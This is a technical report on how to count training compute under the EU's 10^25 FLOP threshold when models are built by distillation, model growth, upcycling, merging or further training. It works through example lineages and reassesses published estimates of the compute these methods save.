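The total can still be small if the student has already been pretrained on text. Suppose Base generates a million answers of 500 tokens each to train a pretrained student with 14 billion parameters. Generating the answers and training the student on them takes 1.1 × 10^20 FLOP in total. If the answers are 20 times as long, the total is 2.2 × 10^21 FLOP, about 1/4,500 of the EU's threshold of 10^25.

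Whether reasoning distillation is the best use of compute depends on the task. *Scale or Reason?* compared models with equal compute for training and use. Larger models trained on ordinary answers were at or near the best result in most comparisons. Reasoning distillation consistently helped with open-ended tasks but not with multiple-choice questions. An auditor who relied on multiple-choice tests could therefore miss much of what a student model had gained.

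On-policy distillation can pass on skills a teacher gained through reinforcement learning. Bao and colleagues studied this on mathematics problems, using Qwen2.5 models of five sizes from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They trained a teacher at each size and paired it with students of every size. When student and teacher were the same size, the student's best score was within half a percentage point of the score from direct reinforcement learning.

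Every student larger than its teacher achieved a best score above the teacher's. The 14-billion-parameter student reached 77.7% with the smallest teacher and 87.3% with the largest. The smallest student, however, did better with a 3-billion-parameter teacher (40.8%) than with a 14-billion-parameter one (37.7%).

A developer could therefore run reinforcement learning on a small model and transfer much of the benefit to a large one. It is unclear how many FLOP this would save, if any. If a simple program checks the answers, reinforcement learning takes 8 FLOP per parameter per token, and on-policy distillation with a tiny teacher takes almost exactly the same, so distillation saves compute on the large model only if it needs fewer tokens. Bao and colleagues measured progress by how far the student had moved from its starting point, which doesn't show how many tokens, if any, distillation saves.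 They ran each pairing once, on one family of models and one subject.

Passing the skill up through a chain of intermediate models produced a weaker final student than having the student learn directly from the smallest teacher. The chain involved more training runs, so a lineage's total compute can rise while capability falls.

A student can also keep the skill its developer wanted and lose others. Ghita, Desai and Boier (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Specific LLM Distillation*, made smaller models for finance by removing parts of a larger one and distilling into what remained. Performance on finance tasks fell gradually as the models shrank, but general knowledge collapsed much earlier. Training on written-out reasoning restored some of that knowledge. These students were built from an earlier model's weights as well as its outputs, so they have inherited compute too.

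### The claim of a tenfold saving

Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that distillation, kickstarting and reincarnation can cut the compute needed to reach a given capability level by a factor of up to about ten, and they use this figure to propose lower thresholds. Their evidence for language models, however, supports a much smaller reduction.

One estimate of the compute saved by distillation, which trains a student model on a teacher model's outputs, starts from the observation that students can be about ten times smaller than their teachers. It assumes that developers can therefore reach comparable capabilities with a tenth of the compute. Its examples include TinyBERT, which is 7.5 times smaller than its teacher BERT, and Orca, which learned from OpenAI's ChatGPT and GPT-4 and took a tenth of ChatGPT's compute. But any model with a tenth of the parameters takes a tenth of the compute to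 train on the same text, with or without a teacher. Measuring the saving from distillation requires comparing models that perform equally well.

Pistillo and Villalobos do make that comparison in a chart based on data from MiniLLM, a distillation method for language models. The best distilled models match models trained without distillation while using 60% less compute, a factor of 2.5.

The figures close to ten come from agents. Schmitt and colleagues report that a kickstarted agent matched one trained from scratch in almost ten times fewer steps, and that its final performance was 42% higher. The kickstarted agent had several teachers, each an expert in one task, and the step count excludes their training. For reincarnation, Pistillo and Villalobos cite work by Agarwal and colleagues, which found a saving of 10 to 15 times for matching the earlier agent and 2 to 5 times for surpassing it.

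| Evidence | Type of model | Saving at equal performance |
|---|---|---|
| Busbridge and colleagues, 500 million parameters | Language model | about 1.3 times |
| Busbridge and colleagues, 10 billion parameters | Language model | about 2 times |
| MiniLLM data in Pistillo and Villalobos | Language model | 2.5 times |
| Schmitt and colleagues | Agent, kickstarted | almost 10 times, in steps |
| Agarwal and colleagues, as cited by Pistillo and Villalobos | Agent, reincarnated | 10 to 15 times to match, 2 to 5 to surpass |

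The agent results may not carry over to language models. An agent starting from scratch may act almost at random for a long time before it earns a reward, and a teacher can spare it much of that search. A language model in pretraining gets a useful signal from every token, so it has less to gain from a teacher. Reinforcement learning for reasoning is more like training those agents, so a teacher could plausibly save more compute there. The results on Qwen2.5 are consistent with a larger saving but don't measure it.

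The factor a regulator uses to estimate adjusted compute can determine whether a model exceeds the EU threshold. A student trained with 2 × 10^24 FLOP would count as 2 × 10^25 at a factor of ten, which is twice the threshold, but as 5 × 10^24 at a factor of 2.5, which is half of it. A regulator who applied a single factor to every distilled model would also ignore the finding that the benefit shrinks as the student trains on more text.

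### The total for Distilled

Distilled has 14 billion parameters and learns from 10 trillion tokens of text written by Base. If its developer uses all of the text once, the compute is

```
Training Distilled    6 × (14 × 10^9) × (10 × 10^12)  =  8.4 × 10^23 FLOP
Writing the text      2 × (70 × 10^9) × (10 × 10^12)  =  1.4 × 10^24 FLOP
Subtotal                                                 2.24 × 10^24 FLOP
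Training Base         6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12)  =  6.3 × 10^24 FLOP
Total                                                    8.54 × 10^24 FLOP
```

Generating the text takes about 1.7 times as much compute as training the student on it. Generation takes more compute than training whenever the teacher has more than three times as many parameters as the student and each token is used once. A developer who reports only the student's training would leave out more than 60% of the compute newly spent on Distilled, and 90% of the total.

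Such omissions have already caused confusion. Casper and colleagues cite the Chinese company DeepSeek, which reported direct development costs of less than $6 million for its model DeepSeek-V3. That figure left out the cost of training R1, the reasoning model that served as a teacher.

All the totals for Distilled are below 10^25 FLOP, but they assume that the developer kept everything Base generated. Developers who want good training data often generate several answers to each prompt and keep the best. If Base generated 30 trillion tokens and the developer kept a third, generating them would take 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP. The new compute would rise to 5.04 × 10^24, and the total including Base's training would be 1.13 × 10^25, above the threshold. The finished training set would look the same in both cases, so an auditor would need records of what Base generated to tell them apart.

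The developer may also train more than one model on the text. If it trains five students of this size on the same 10 trillion tokens, Base still generates the text only once. Counting the full 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP for each student would give a total of 7 × 10^24 FLOP, five times the compute used to generate the text. Dividing the compute equally would add 2.8 × 10^23 FLOP to each student's count, but that share would shrink whenever the developer trained another student on the text.

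## Counting compute when a trained model is made larger

In model expansion, a developer uses the weights of a small trained model as the starting point for a larger one and then trains the larger model. A token takes more compute after the enlargement than before it, so each stage needs its own term:

C = 6 × P_1 × D_1 + 6 × P_2 × D_2

P_1 and D_1 are the small model's parameters and training tokens, and P_2 and D_2 are the large model's. If the large model has experts, P_2 includes only the active parameters. The first term is inherited compute and the second is fresh compute. Enlarging the model adds almost no compute because it mostly consists of copying numbers.

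The formula assumes that the developer trains every weight in the larger model. Some developers freeze the old weights and train only the new ones. The frozen weights still take 2 FLOP per parameter per token in the forward pass, and usually another 2 in the backward pass, which has to go through them to reach new weights in earlier layers. Freezing therefore usually saves only the 2 FLOP per parameter per token needed to compute gradients for the frozen weights. An auditor who counts only the new parameters will get too low a figure.

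### Widening a layer

A neuron is a unit in a network layer that combines its inputs using its incoming weights and passes the result on through its outgoing weights. Chen, Goodfellow and Shlens (2015), in *Net2Net*, showed how to add neurons or layers without changing what a network computes. They called this a function-preserving transformation. To widen a layer, the developer copies a neuron with its incoming weights and divides each outgoing weight between the original and the copy.

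Suppose a layer has two neurons, which produce the values 2 and 1 for some input, and their outgoing weights are 3 and 4. Copying the first neuron and halving its outgoing weight gives the same output:

```
Two neurons      3 × 2  +  4 × 1              =  10
Three neurons    1.5 × 2  +  4 × 1  +  1.5 × 2  =  10
```

The copy produces the same value as the original for any input, so the output does not change. The larger model therefore starts training with everything the smaller one had learned.

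This exact match also creates a problem, because the original neuron and its copy stay identical during training. The adjustment to a neuron's weights depends on its inputs, its value and its outgoing weight, which are the same for both neurons, so both receive the same adjustments at every step. The layer has three neurons and uses more compute per token, but it can compute only what two neurons could. The added size helps only once the two neurons' weights differ.

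One remedy is to divide the outgoing weight unevenly. With weights of 1 and 2 instead of 1.5 and 1.5, the output is still 10, but training now adjusts the two neurons by different amounts. Another remedy is to add random noise to the new weights, which slightly changes the output. Du, Luo and colleagues compared the two on language models in *Stacking Your Transformers* (2024). After 40 billion tokens of training, a widened model with 20% noise scored 0.41 percentage points higher on average than one with only the uneven split.

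Doubling the width of every layer roughly quadruples a model's parameter count, because most of the weights form grids that connect one layer's neurons to another's, and both sides of each grid double. To double the parameter count, a developer would widen the layers by only about 40%.

### Stacking layers and learning how to grow

A developer can also make a model deeper. *Net2Net* did this by adding layers that at first pass their input through unchanged. Stacking is a cruder method in which the developer repeats the small model's sequence of layers, so that a model with layers 1-2-3 becomes 1-2-3-1-2-3. This changes the output, because the second copy of layer 1 receives the output of layer 3, which it was never trained to process.

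Stacking nevertheless gave the best results when Du and colleagues compared four ways of setting the new weights: copying old ones, learning a formula for them, setting some of them to zero and choosing them at random. They used each method to add depth and to add width, each time training a model with 400 million parameters on 10 billion tokens, enlarging it to 1.1 billion parameters and training it on another 97.5 billion tokens. Three of the four ways of adding depth beat training from scratch, stacking by the widest margin, but none of the ways of adding width did. Preserving the function is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a head start. The researchers have no theory of why stacking works.

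Their other tests suggest that the benefit comes from groups of layers that learned to work together. Stacking untrained layers gave no advantage, but stacking a small model trained on just 1 billion tokens gave a clear one. Repeating each layer in place, as in 1-1-2-2-3-3, worked as well as stacking at first but then fell behind. Repeating only the front half of the small model gave a worse result than training from scratch.

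Wang, Panda and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Grow Pretrained Models for Efficient Transformer Training*, let training decide how to use the old weights. Their method, LiGO, makes each new weight a weighted sum of old ones:

W_large = M × W_small

LiGO computes the large model's weights from the small model's using a table of coefficients, M. Copying neurons and stacking layers are special cases of M. The full table would be far too big to learn, so LiGO builds it from small parts that handle width and depth separately. The developer trains these parts for 100 steps, uses them to fill in the large model's weights, and then trains that model as usual. In one experiment, the 100 steps took 3.6 × 10^15 FLOP, which is negligible compared with the 400,000 steps of ordinary training.

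LiGO combines only weights of the same type. *Reusing Pretrained Models by Multi-linear Operators for Efficient Training* (Pan, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) describes Mango, a method in which each new weight can depend on every weight in the small model.

### What growth saved in experiments

The table shows how much less compute a grown model needed to match a model of the same size trained from scratch. BERT-Base and GPT2-Medium are early language models, and DeiT-B classifies images.

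| Method and source | Model after growth | Compute saved | Small model's training counted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiGO, Wang and colleagues | BERT-Base | 44.7% | apparently not |
| LiGO, Wang and colleagues | GPT2-Medium, 345 million parameters | 22.5% | apparently not |
| LiGO, Wang and colleagues | DeiT-B | 55.4% | apparently not |
| Mango, Pan and colleagues | DeiT-B | 76.4% | probably not |
| Stacking, Du and colleagues | 7 billion parameters, 300 billion tokens | 35% | yes |
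| Stacking, Du and colleagues | 410 million parameters, 700 billion tokens | 24% | yes |

Wang and colleagues say they include the compute for learning the growth map, but they don't mention the small model's training. Pan and colleagues argue for growing models partly because so many small models are already available, which suggests that they don't count the compute used to train them.

Counting the compute used to train the small model could change these results a great deal. GPT2-Medium grew from a model with 117 million parameters, about a third of its size. If the smaller model had been trained on as many tokens as a GPT2-Medium trained from scratch, its training would have taken 34% as much compute. That exceeds the 22.5% saved, so the two stages together would have used about 11% more compute than training from scratch. For BERT-Base, the small model's layers have about 22% as many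 weights as the large model's. On the same assumption, the saving would fall by half, to about 22%.

In stacking, the small model adds little compute because Du and colleagues trained it on only 10 billion tokens. At a quarter of the final size, that takes as much compute as training the full-size model on 2.5 billion tokens, or about 1% of the compute for the 7-billion-parameter model. The stacked model needed the equivalent of 194 billion tokens to reach the loss that a conventional model reached with 300 billion.

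The paper calls this a 54.6% speedup, which readers could easily mistake for a saving of more than half. It defines speedup as the compute for training from scratch divided by the compute for the grown model, minus 1. Since 300 / 194 is 1.546, the speedup is 54.6%, but the compute saved is 1 − 194 / 300, or 35%. Pistillo and Villalobos give a saving of about 50% for grown models in which the small model's training took 1% of the total. Both numbers fit the stacking experiments, but if those experiments are the source, the saving is closer to a third.

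The results for adding width also conflict. LiGO saved 41.6% on BERT when it added only width, but no method of adding width helped in the stacking experiments, including a learned map like LiGO's. The two groups used different types of language model and gave their small models different amounts of training, and either difference could explain the conflict.

### Turning a dense model into experts

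In a transformer, each layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. To upcycle a dense model, the developer copies each feed-forward block several times to make the experts and copies everything else once. The developer also adds a router, a small network with random starting weights that picks a few experts for each token. All the experts are identical at first, so the new model gives the same output as the dense model whichever experts the router picks.

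Liew, Kato and Takase (2025) studied a common design with eight experts, two of which process each token, in *Scaling Laws for Upcycling Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*. In their models, the feed-forward block holds three quarters of a layer's weights, so upcycling multiplies total parameters by 6.25 but active parameters by only 1.75. Each token then takes 1.75 times as much compute as before.

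Suppose a developer upcycled Base in this way and trained the result on 3 trillion tokens. Base's 70 billion parameters would become about 437 billion, of which 122.5 billion would be active. The fresh compute would be 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP, and the total including Base would be 8.5 × 10^24, below the EU's threshold. Counting all 437 billion parameters by mistake would raise the total to 1.4 × 10^25, above the threshold.

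The copied experts also have to diverge before the extra parameters are useful. The router helps by sending different tokens to different experts, so their weights are updated differently. But the better trained the dense model was, the closer its weights already are to a good solution, and the harder it is for the copies to specialise. Liew and colleagues offer this explanation for their main result, though they call it intuition and say the mechanism lacks a theory.

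They trained dense models with up to 1 billion parameters, upcycled them at different points and fitted this formula to the loss:

```
L = 16.3 × D_1^(-0.043) × D_2^(-0.085 + 0.0008 × ln D_1)
       + 8.53 / P_1^0.112 + 0.165
```

D_1 is the number of tokens used to train the dense model, D_2 the number used after upcycling, and P_1 the dense model's parameter count. More dense training lowers the loss at the start, but it also brings the exponent of D_2 closer to zero, so that later training achieves less. For an expert model trained from scratch, the formula is

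L = 32.0 / D^0.161 + 7.05 / P_1^0.080 + 0.165

In this formula, training on ten times as many tokens reduces the first term by 31%. For an upcycled model whose dense parent saw a trillion tokens, the same increase in D_2 reduces it by only about 14%. The model trained from scratch starts far behind but catches up as both models train on more tokens.

Liew and colleagues calculate the point beyond which an expert model trained from scratch does better than an upcycled one with the same new compute. Past this point, the dense model's training brings no benefit. If the dense model and its upcycled version each train on the same number of tokens, the point is about 4 billion tokens for a dense model with 1 billion parameters, and lower for larger models.

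The advantage lasts longer when the dense model gets much more training before upcycling than the expert model gets afterward. According to the two formulas, a model with 1 billion parameters that trains on 2 trillion tokens, then on another 100 billion after upcycling, would match an expert model trained from scratch on about 195 billion. The 2 trillion tokens of dense training would therefore replace about 95 billion tokens of training from scratch, or about one-twentieth as many. This estimate is an extrapolation, because the experiments used at most a few hundred billion tokens.

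Earlier results on upcycling seemed to conflict. As Liew and colleagues recount, Komatsuzaki and colleagues, who introduced the technique in 2022, found that an expert model trained from scratch needed 120% of the dense model's tokens to catch up. At that rate, a dense model trained on 2 trillion tokens and upcycled with another 0.4 trillion would match an expert model trained from scratch on 2.4 trillion. Upcycling would take five sixths fewer new tokens, but the total including the dense model's training would be the same. Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2024 that a model trained from scratch could catch up using fewer tokens than the dense model had. Either outcome is possible under the scaling law, depending on model size and how long the dense model trained.

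Liew and colleagues found that upcycling is a poor choice for a developer without a trained model to start from. With a fixed budget, training an expert model or a dense model directly gave a lower loss than training a dense model and then upcycling it. Upcycling is attractive mainly when someone has already trained the dense model, and the inherited compute can then be many times the fresh compute.

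### Growth in production models

When Du and colleagues reviewed the field in 2024, they knew of only one large language model whose developers had used growth to speed up pretraining. That model, FLM-101B, had no counterpart trained from scratch, so its developers couldn't say how much compute they had saved.

A more recent case is LongCat-Flash, a mixture-of-experts model from the Chinese company Meituan. According to the *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025), Meituan trained a 14-layer model on tens of billions of tokens, stacked two copies to make 28 layers and continued training. The company showed the advantage of growth on a smaller model with 6 billion active parameters, but did not measure the saving at full size.

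The inherited compute in such a design is tiny. If the 14-layer model was trained on 50 billion tokens, that took about as much compute as training the full-size model on 25 billion. In a run of 10 trillion tokens, that is 0.25% of the total. It makes no practical difference whether a rule includes this compute, and one company did all the training anyway.

When the developers stacked the small model, they kept its training state, including the counter of training examples. An auditor who multiplied the final token count by the final parameter count would therefore count twice the compute actually used on the early tokens. The error is small here, but it grows with the share of training done before the enlargement.

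Other developers start from finished models. SOLAR and Llama Pro add copied layers to existing models such as Meta's Llama 2, and Skywork-MoE is a large expert model made by upcycling. In these cases the inherited compute can exceed the new compute, and it may come from another company. Skywork-MoE's developers suggest upcycling only if the compute available for the new training is less than twice what the dense model took, a rule of thumb that Liew and colleagues consider rough.

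### The range of 20% to 76%

Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that model expansion saves between 20% and 76% of training compute, and use this range to propose lower thresholds for expanded models. The top figure is Mango's result for DeiT-B, an image classifier. For language models, they quote smaller savings from the same work, 59.9% for a small GPT model and 39.2% for BERT-Base. The lower end matches LiGO's result for GPT2-Medium and is close to the saving of up to 22% from another method, staged training. Most of these experiments used models with well under a billion parameters.

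The largest controlled comparison, between the two models with 7 billion parameters, supports a saving of about 35%. Training the conventional model took 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, about 1/800 of the EU's 10^25 threshold, so applying any of these percentages to models near the threshold means extrapolating far beyond the scale tested.

Some of the evidence suggests that stacking would still help at that scale. The saving didn't shrink as Du and colleagues moved from 1.1 billion parameters to 3 billion and 7 billion, but it did shrink with longer training. For a model with 410 million parameters, it fell from 35% at 400 billion tokens to 24% at 700 billion. If both token counts refer to the conventional model, stacking saved about 139 billion tokens in the shorter run and 166 billion in the longer one, an increase of only about 19% for a run that was 75% longer.

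The saving to expect for a frontier model depends on whether the length of a run is measured in tokens or in tokens per parameter. A model trained on 15 trillion tokens uses more than 20 times as many as the 410-million-parameter model did, and a head start of a few hundred billion tokens would be a small part of that. But the small model had the longer run relative to its size, with about 1,700 tokens per parameter compared with 214 for Base. If the saving depends on this ratio, a quarter to a third could remain at the frontier. Du and colleagues expect a benefit even after 8 trillion tokens, based on a curve fitted to the gap in loss. However, they compared models before the end of the planned learning-rate schedule, and the gap could change once the rate has come down.

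A saving of 76% has no support from large language models. A regulator who needs a single figure for stacking could defend something between 24% and 35%, provided the small model had only brief training. A finished model that someone enlarges later is a different case. For stacking, Du and colleagues give a formula for how long the small model should train:

log10 d = 0.88 × log10 P_2 + 163.27 / log10 C − 5.74

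where d is the number of tokens and C is the compute budget. For a model with 140 billion parameters and a budget of 8.82 × 10^24 FLOP, it gives about 41 billion tokens. Base trained on 15 trillion, more than 350 times as many. The longest training the researchers gave any small model before stacking was 50 billion tokens, so their savings may not apply to a model like Base.

### The total for Enlarged

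The developer of Enlarged doubles Base to 140 billion parameters, for instance by stacking two copies of its layers, and trains the result on 3 trillion tokens:

```
Inherited   6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12)   =  6.3 × 10^24 FLOP
Fresh       6 × (140 × 10^9) × (3 × 10^12)   =  2.52 × 10^24 FLOP
Total                                           8.82 × 10^24 FLOP
```

The total is 12% below the EU's threshold of 10^25, and training on another 1.4 trillion tokens would push it over. The developer used a fifth as many tokens as it did to train Base, but each token now takes twice as much compute, so the fresh compute is 40% of the compute used to train Base.

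The two stages need separate parameter counts. Multiplying all 18 trillion tokens by the final 140 billion parameters gives 1.51 × 10^25 FLOP, which wrongly puts the model above the threshold. Using the original 70 billion throughout gives 7.56 × 10^24, which is 14% too low.

If the developer froze Base's weights and trained only the 70 billion new ones, each token would take 4 FLOP per frozen parameter and 6 per new one. The fresh compute would be about 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP, and the total would be 8.4 × 10^24. Counting only the new parameters would give 1.26 × 10^24 FLOP, which leaves out 40% of the fresh compute.

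The range of 20% to 76% gives odd results for this model. A saving of 20% means that the fresh compute is 80% of what training from scratch would have needed, so the adjusted compute would be 2.52 × 10^24 / 0.8, or 3.15 × 10^24 FLOP. At 76% it would be 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP, just above the threshold. The figure of 3.15 × 10^24 is half the compute used to train Base, which would mean that doubling the model and training it on another 3 trillion tokens had made it much worse.

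The lineage of Enlarged gives better limits on its adjusted compute. If the new training at least recovers what Base could do, the adjusted compute is no less than about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. It is unlikely to exceed 1.51 × 10^25 FLOP, the compute for training a 140-billion-parameter model on all 18 trillion tokens from scratch. The threshold lies between these limits, so an auditor would have to test Enlarged against models trained from scratch to know whether its adjusted compute exceeds the threshold.

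## Adding up a lineage and judging what inherited compute is worth

A lineage total can combine fresh compute, inherited compute and the compute used to train a teacher. The table lists each separately, in FLOP, for Base and its three descendants.

| Model | Parameters | Fresh | Inherited | Teacher's training | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 70 billion | 6.3 × 10^24 | 0 | 0 | 6.3 × 10^24 |
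| Further-trained | 70 billion | 4.2 × 10^24 | 6.3 × 10^24 | 0 | 1.05 × 10^25 |
| Enlarged | 140 billion | 2.52 × 10^24 | 6.3 × 10^24 | 0 | 8.82 × 10^24 |
| Distilled | 14 billion | 2.24 × 10^24 | 0 | 6.3 × 10^24 | 8.54 × 10^24 |

The fresh compute for Distilled includes the compute Base used to generate the training text. If a rule excludes the teacher's training, this fresh compute is Distilled's total.

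The models' ranking depends on the column. Enlarged has the most parameters, Base has the most fresh compute, and Further-trained has the highest total compute. Distilled has the fewest parameters and the least fresh compute, but its total compute is higher than Base's.

### What each measure hides

Parameter counts can rise without any gain in capability. Copying Base's layers doubles its size using almost no compute, and the larger model is no better than Base until someone trains it. Further training can add any amount of compute without changing the parameter count.

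Distillation can also fit much of a large model's ability into a smaller one. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, an early distilled language model that kept 97% of the capabilities of its teacher, BERT, with 40% fewer parameters. Training DistilBERT took 3% of the compute used to train BERT. Including BERT's training would raise the figure to 103%, before adding the compute for running BERT as a teacher.

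Counting only fresh compute leaves out the head start a model gets from the one it was built on. Enlarged took 40% as much fresh compute as Base, but it should be at least as capable because it started with everything Base had learned.

The total includes the head start but counts every operation equally, however much it improves the model. Further-trained's total is 67% higher than Base's. If its developer used the extra compute for ordinary pretraining, the formula Busbridge and colleagues fitted to such training predicts that loss would fall only from 1.66 to 1.65. Using the same compute for reinforcement learning could raise scores on reasoning tests much more than pretraining would, but the total would be the same.

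Published estimates often use a narrower definition than an auditor needs. Epoch AI adds up pretraining and later training without weighting them, and leaves out the generation of synthetic data. By that method, Distilled's total would be 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP, a tenth of the figure in the table. Few real models depend on generated text as heavily as Distilled does. For Microsoft's phi-4, which Epoch AI considers a relatively extreme case, generating the data took about a quarter of the pretraining compute budget.

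### Counting a shared ancestor once

Merging models that share an ancestor creates a risk of counting the ancestor's training run twice. Suppose one company trains Base on 2 trillion tokens of code to make Coder, and another trains Base on 2 trillion tokens of mathematics to make Solver. Each run takes 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP. A third company then averages the weights of Coder and Solver.

```
Coder     6.3 × 10^24 + 8.4 × 10^23  =  7.14 × 10^24 FLOP
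Solver    6.3 × 10^24 + 8.4 × 10^23  =  7.14 × 10^24 FLOP

Adding the two totals                           1.43 × 10^25 FLOP
Counting each run once
  6.3 × 10^24 + 8.4 × 10^23 + 8.4 × 10^23   =  7.98 × 10^24 FLOP
```

Adding the two totals counts Base's training twice, which puts the merged model well above the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The correct figure is 20% below the threshold.

An auditor can avoid the error by listing training runs instead of models. The list for a merged model contains every run that appears in the list of at least one parent, and each run appears once:

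runs(merged) = runs(Coder) ∪ runs(Solver)

The total is the sum over this list, plus the negligible compute for the merge. With two parents, subtracting the shared compute from the sum of their totals gives the same answer, but the list is safer when there are many. If someone merged ten versions of Base, each fine-tuned with 1% of Base's compute, adding their totals would give 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, while counting each run once would give 6.9 × 10^24.

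The list must record which checkpoint each developer used. If Coder's developer had started from a copy of Base saved after 12 trillion tokens, Coder would inherit only 5.04 × 10^24 FLOP. The auditor would split Base's training into two entries at that checkpoint, with Coder inheriting the first and Solver inheriting both.

One model can also be both ancestor and teacher. If the developer of Further-trained had trained it on text generated by Base, the compute used to train Base would still count once, and the compute used to generate the text would be a separate entry.

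Adding up the totals for a family of models can also count shared training more than once. The four totals in the first table add up to 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP, but the developers used only 1.5 × 10^25 between them, because the sum includes Base's training four times. Epoch AI avoids a similar problem in its list of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP by listing Llama 3.1 405B once and not counting its variants and fine-tuned versions separately. Casper and colleagues suggest that policymakers could regulate developers or model families instead of individual models when several are nearly the same. They leave open how this would work, and their accounting principles don't include a rule for shared ancestors.

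Even a correct compute total can mislead about what a merged model gained from its parents. *Less is More* (2025) found, in both image and language models, that fine-tuning specialised models for longer could improve them on their own tasks but make the merged model worse. Merged models still classified easy examples correctly but mostly failed on the harder ones. The extra fine-tuning would still add to the merged model's compute total.

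### Comparing adjusted compute with compute spent

The ratio of a model's adjusted compute, A, to the compute spent, C, measures what reuse was worth. If A/C is 2, training from scratch would have needed twice as much compute to reach the same performance.

The ratio is meaningful only if C has a clear definition. For the 14-billion-parameter student that learns from Base's probabilities on 280 billion tokens, A is about 6.1 × 10^22 FLOP. The ratio then depends on how much of the teacher's compute C includes:

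| Included in C | C, in FLOP | A/C |
|---|---|---|
| Training the student | 2.4 × 10^22 | 2.6 |
| Training the student and running Base | 6.3 × 10^22 | 0.98 |
| Both of these and training Base | 6.4 × 10^24 | 0.01 |

For Enlarged, A is between 6.3 × 10^24 and 1.51 × 10^25 FLOP, so the ratio is 2.5 to 6 if C is fresh compute and 0.7 to 1.7 if C is the lineage total. A ratio below 1 on the lineage total would mean that training from scratch could have produced an equally good model with less total compute.

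A also depends on how the auditor measures performance. The auditor can estimate A from the loss on ordinary text. But if a model gained its scores on reasoning tests through reinforcement learning, an A based on matching those scores with pretraining alone could be enormous, or might not exist. The auditor therefore has to specify both the test and the method of training from scratch.

### Why fast-growing budgets limit the benefit

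Matthew Barnett introduced this use of adjusted compute in Epoch AI's *The limited benefit of recycling foundation models* (2023). He asked how much developers of the largest models could gain by repeatedly using each model to train the next. If the gains were large, the best models would improve faster, and companies without access to the previous generation would struggle to compete. He concluded that the gains would be small as long as compute budgets kept growing quickly.

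His argument for training with an older model as teacher rests on two equations. In the notation used here, C_n is the compute spent on generation n, g is the growth in that budget from one generation to the next, and e is the fraction of the previous model's adjusted compute that carries over:

```
C_n = g × C_(n−1)
A_n = C_n + e × A_(n−1)
```

There is no earlier model for the first generation to use, so A and C start out equal. Dividing the second equation by C_n gives

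A_n / C_n = 1 + (e / g) × A_(n−1) / C_(n−1)

Over many generations, the ratio becomes 1 + e/g + (e/g)² and so on. When e is smaller than g, this sum approaches

A / C = g / (g − e)

Suppose budgets quadruple each generation and half of the previous model's adjusted compute carries over. The ratio goes from 1 to 1.125 in the second generation and to 1.141 in the third, and it levels off at 1.14. With a flat budget and the same e, it approaches 2. The following values are an illustration, since e is an assumption and not a measurement:

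| Budget growth per generation (g) | A/C if e = 0.5 | A/C if e = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.11 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 1.14 | 1.33 |
| 2.5 | 1.25 | 1.67 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 1 | 2 | no limit |

The benefit shrinks when budgets grow quickly because each model uses much less compute than the next. The share of compute saved is e/g, or 12.5% for g = 4 and e = 0.5. Once the ratio of A to C has levelled off, reuse no longer makes adjusted compute grow faster. With one generation a year, fivefold growth and e = 0.5, the benefit equals about 24 days of budget growth. With a flat budget and full carry-over, by contrast, each generation adds as much adjusted compute as the first, so A is ten times C after ten generations.

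Barnett calculated the maximum benefit, with e = 1, from growth rates estimated in 2022. For compute budgets growing 4.2-fold a year, he got a ratio of 1.3. If spending stayed fixed and only hardware improved, at about 1.3-fold a year, the ratio would be 4.1. Better training methods make each operation more productive and so reduce the relative value of older models. When he included them, the ratios fell to 1.1 and 1.4.

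He was more doubtful about reusing weights. A developer who keeps old weights usually also keeps much of the old model's design, and may miss some of the improvement that a new design would bring. In his second model, all the old adjusted compute carries over, but new training captures only a fraction β of the progress in methods. If q is the yearly growth in compute and efficiency combined, his equations imply that reuse beats training from scratch in the long run only when

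β > 1 − 1/q

Barnett estimated q at 10.5, which means β must exceed about 0.9. He therefore expected developers to reuse weights for a few generations at most, and thought teaching from outputs was more likely to last.

### What the growth model leaves out

*Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling* (Liew and Kato, 2025) found that the longer a model had already trained, the less each new token achieved. This contradicts the model's assumption that a given amount of new compute adds the same adjusted compute whatever the starting point. The more than 450 experiments, on models with up to 1 billion parameters, either continued training on code or mathematics or first enlarged the model by stacking. The loss followed a formula like the one for upcycling, with an interaction between earlier and new training that was stronger when the model was enlarged. Leaving out this interaction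 raised the formula's error by about a third for continued training on code, and to 2.7 times its original size for stacking.

When Liew and Kato enlarged a model from 0.5 to 1 billion parameters, it beat a new model of the same size after a little training, but the new model overtook it with more. In the growth model's terms, A eventually fell below C, which can't happen in the equation if e is fixed. The formula also predicts that a heavily trained starting model will eventually do worse than a lightly trained one. Liew and Kato tested this with up to about 2,000 tokens per parameter, but the results were too noisy to confirm it.

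The equation can also undervalue later training, because it counts each FLOP of reinforcement learning as one FLOP of training from scratch. This may help explain why companies have kept reusing weights despite Barnett's doubts. They often add a kind of training that the base model lacked instead of repeating its pretraining. Barnett acknowledges that e may change with scale, and that capable models could speed up research into better methods, which would increase the benefit of reuse.

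The result also depends on how often developers start a new generation. Fivefold growth a year is only 2.2-fold growth over six months, so with e = 0.5, starting a generation every six months gives a ratio of 1.29 instead of 1.11.

The most important omission for a regulator is that a company can reuse someone else's model. The equations describe a developer whose budget always grows from the last model's budget. For a smaller company, the general form is

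A / C = 1 + e × A_previous / C

If the earlier model has ten times the adjusted compute of the new run and half of that compute carries over, A is six times C. The benefit of inherited compute can therefore be small on average for the leading developers and still be very large for companies that build on their work.

### Compute growth and open models in 2026

Barnett's premise of rapid growth still holds for the largest training runs. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of four- to sixfold. At those rates, even if each yearly generation inherited all the compute behind the previous one, the ratio would be only 1.2 to 1.33.

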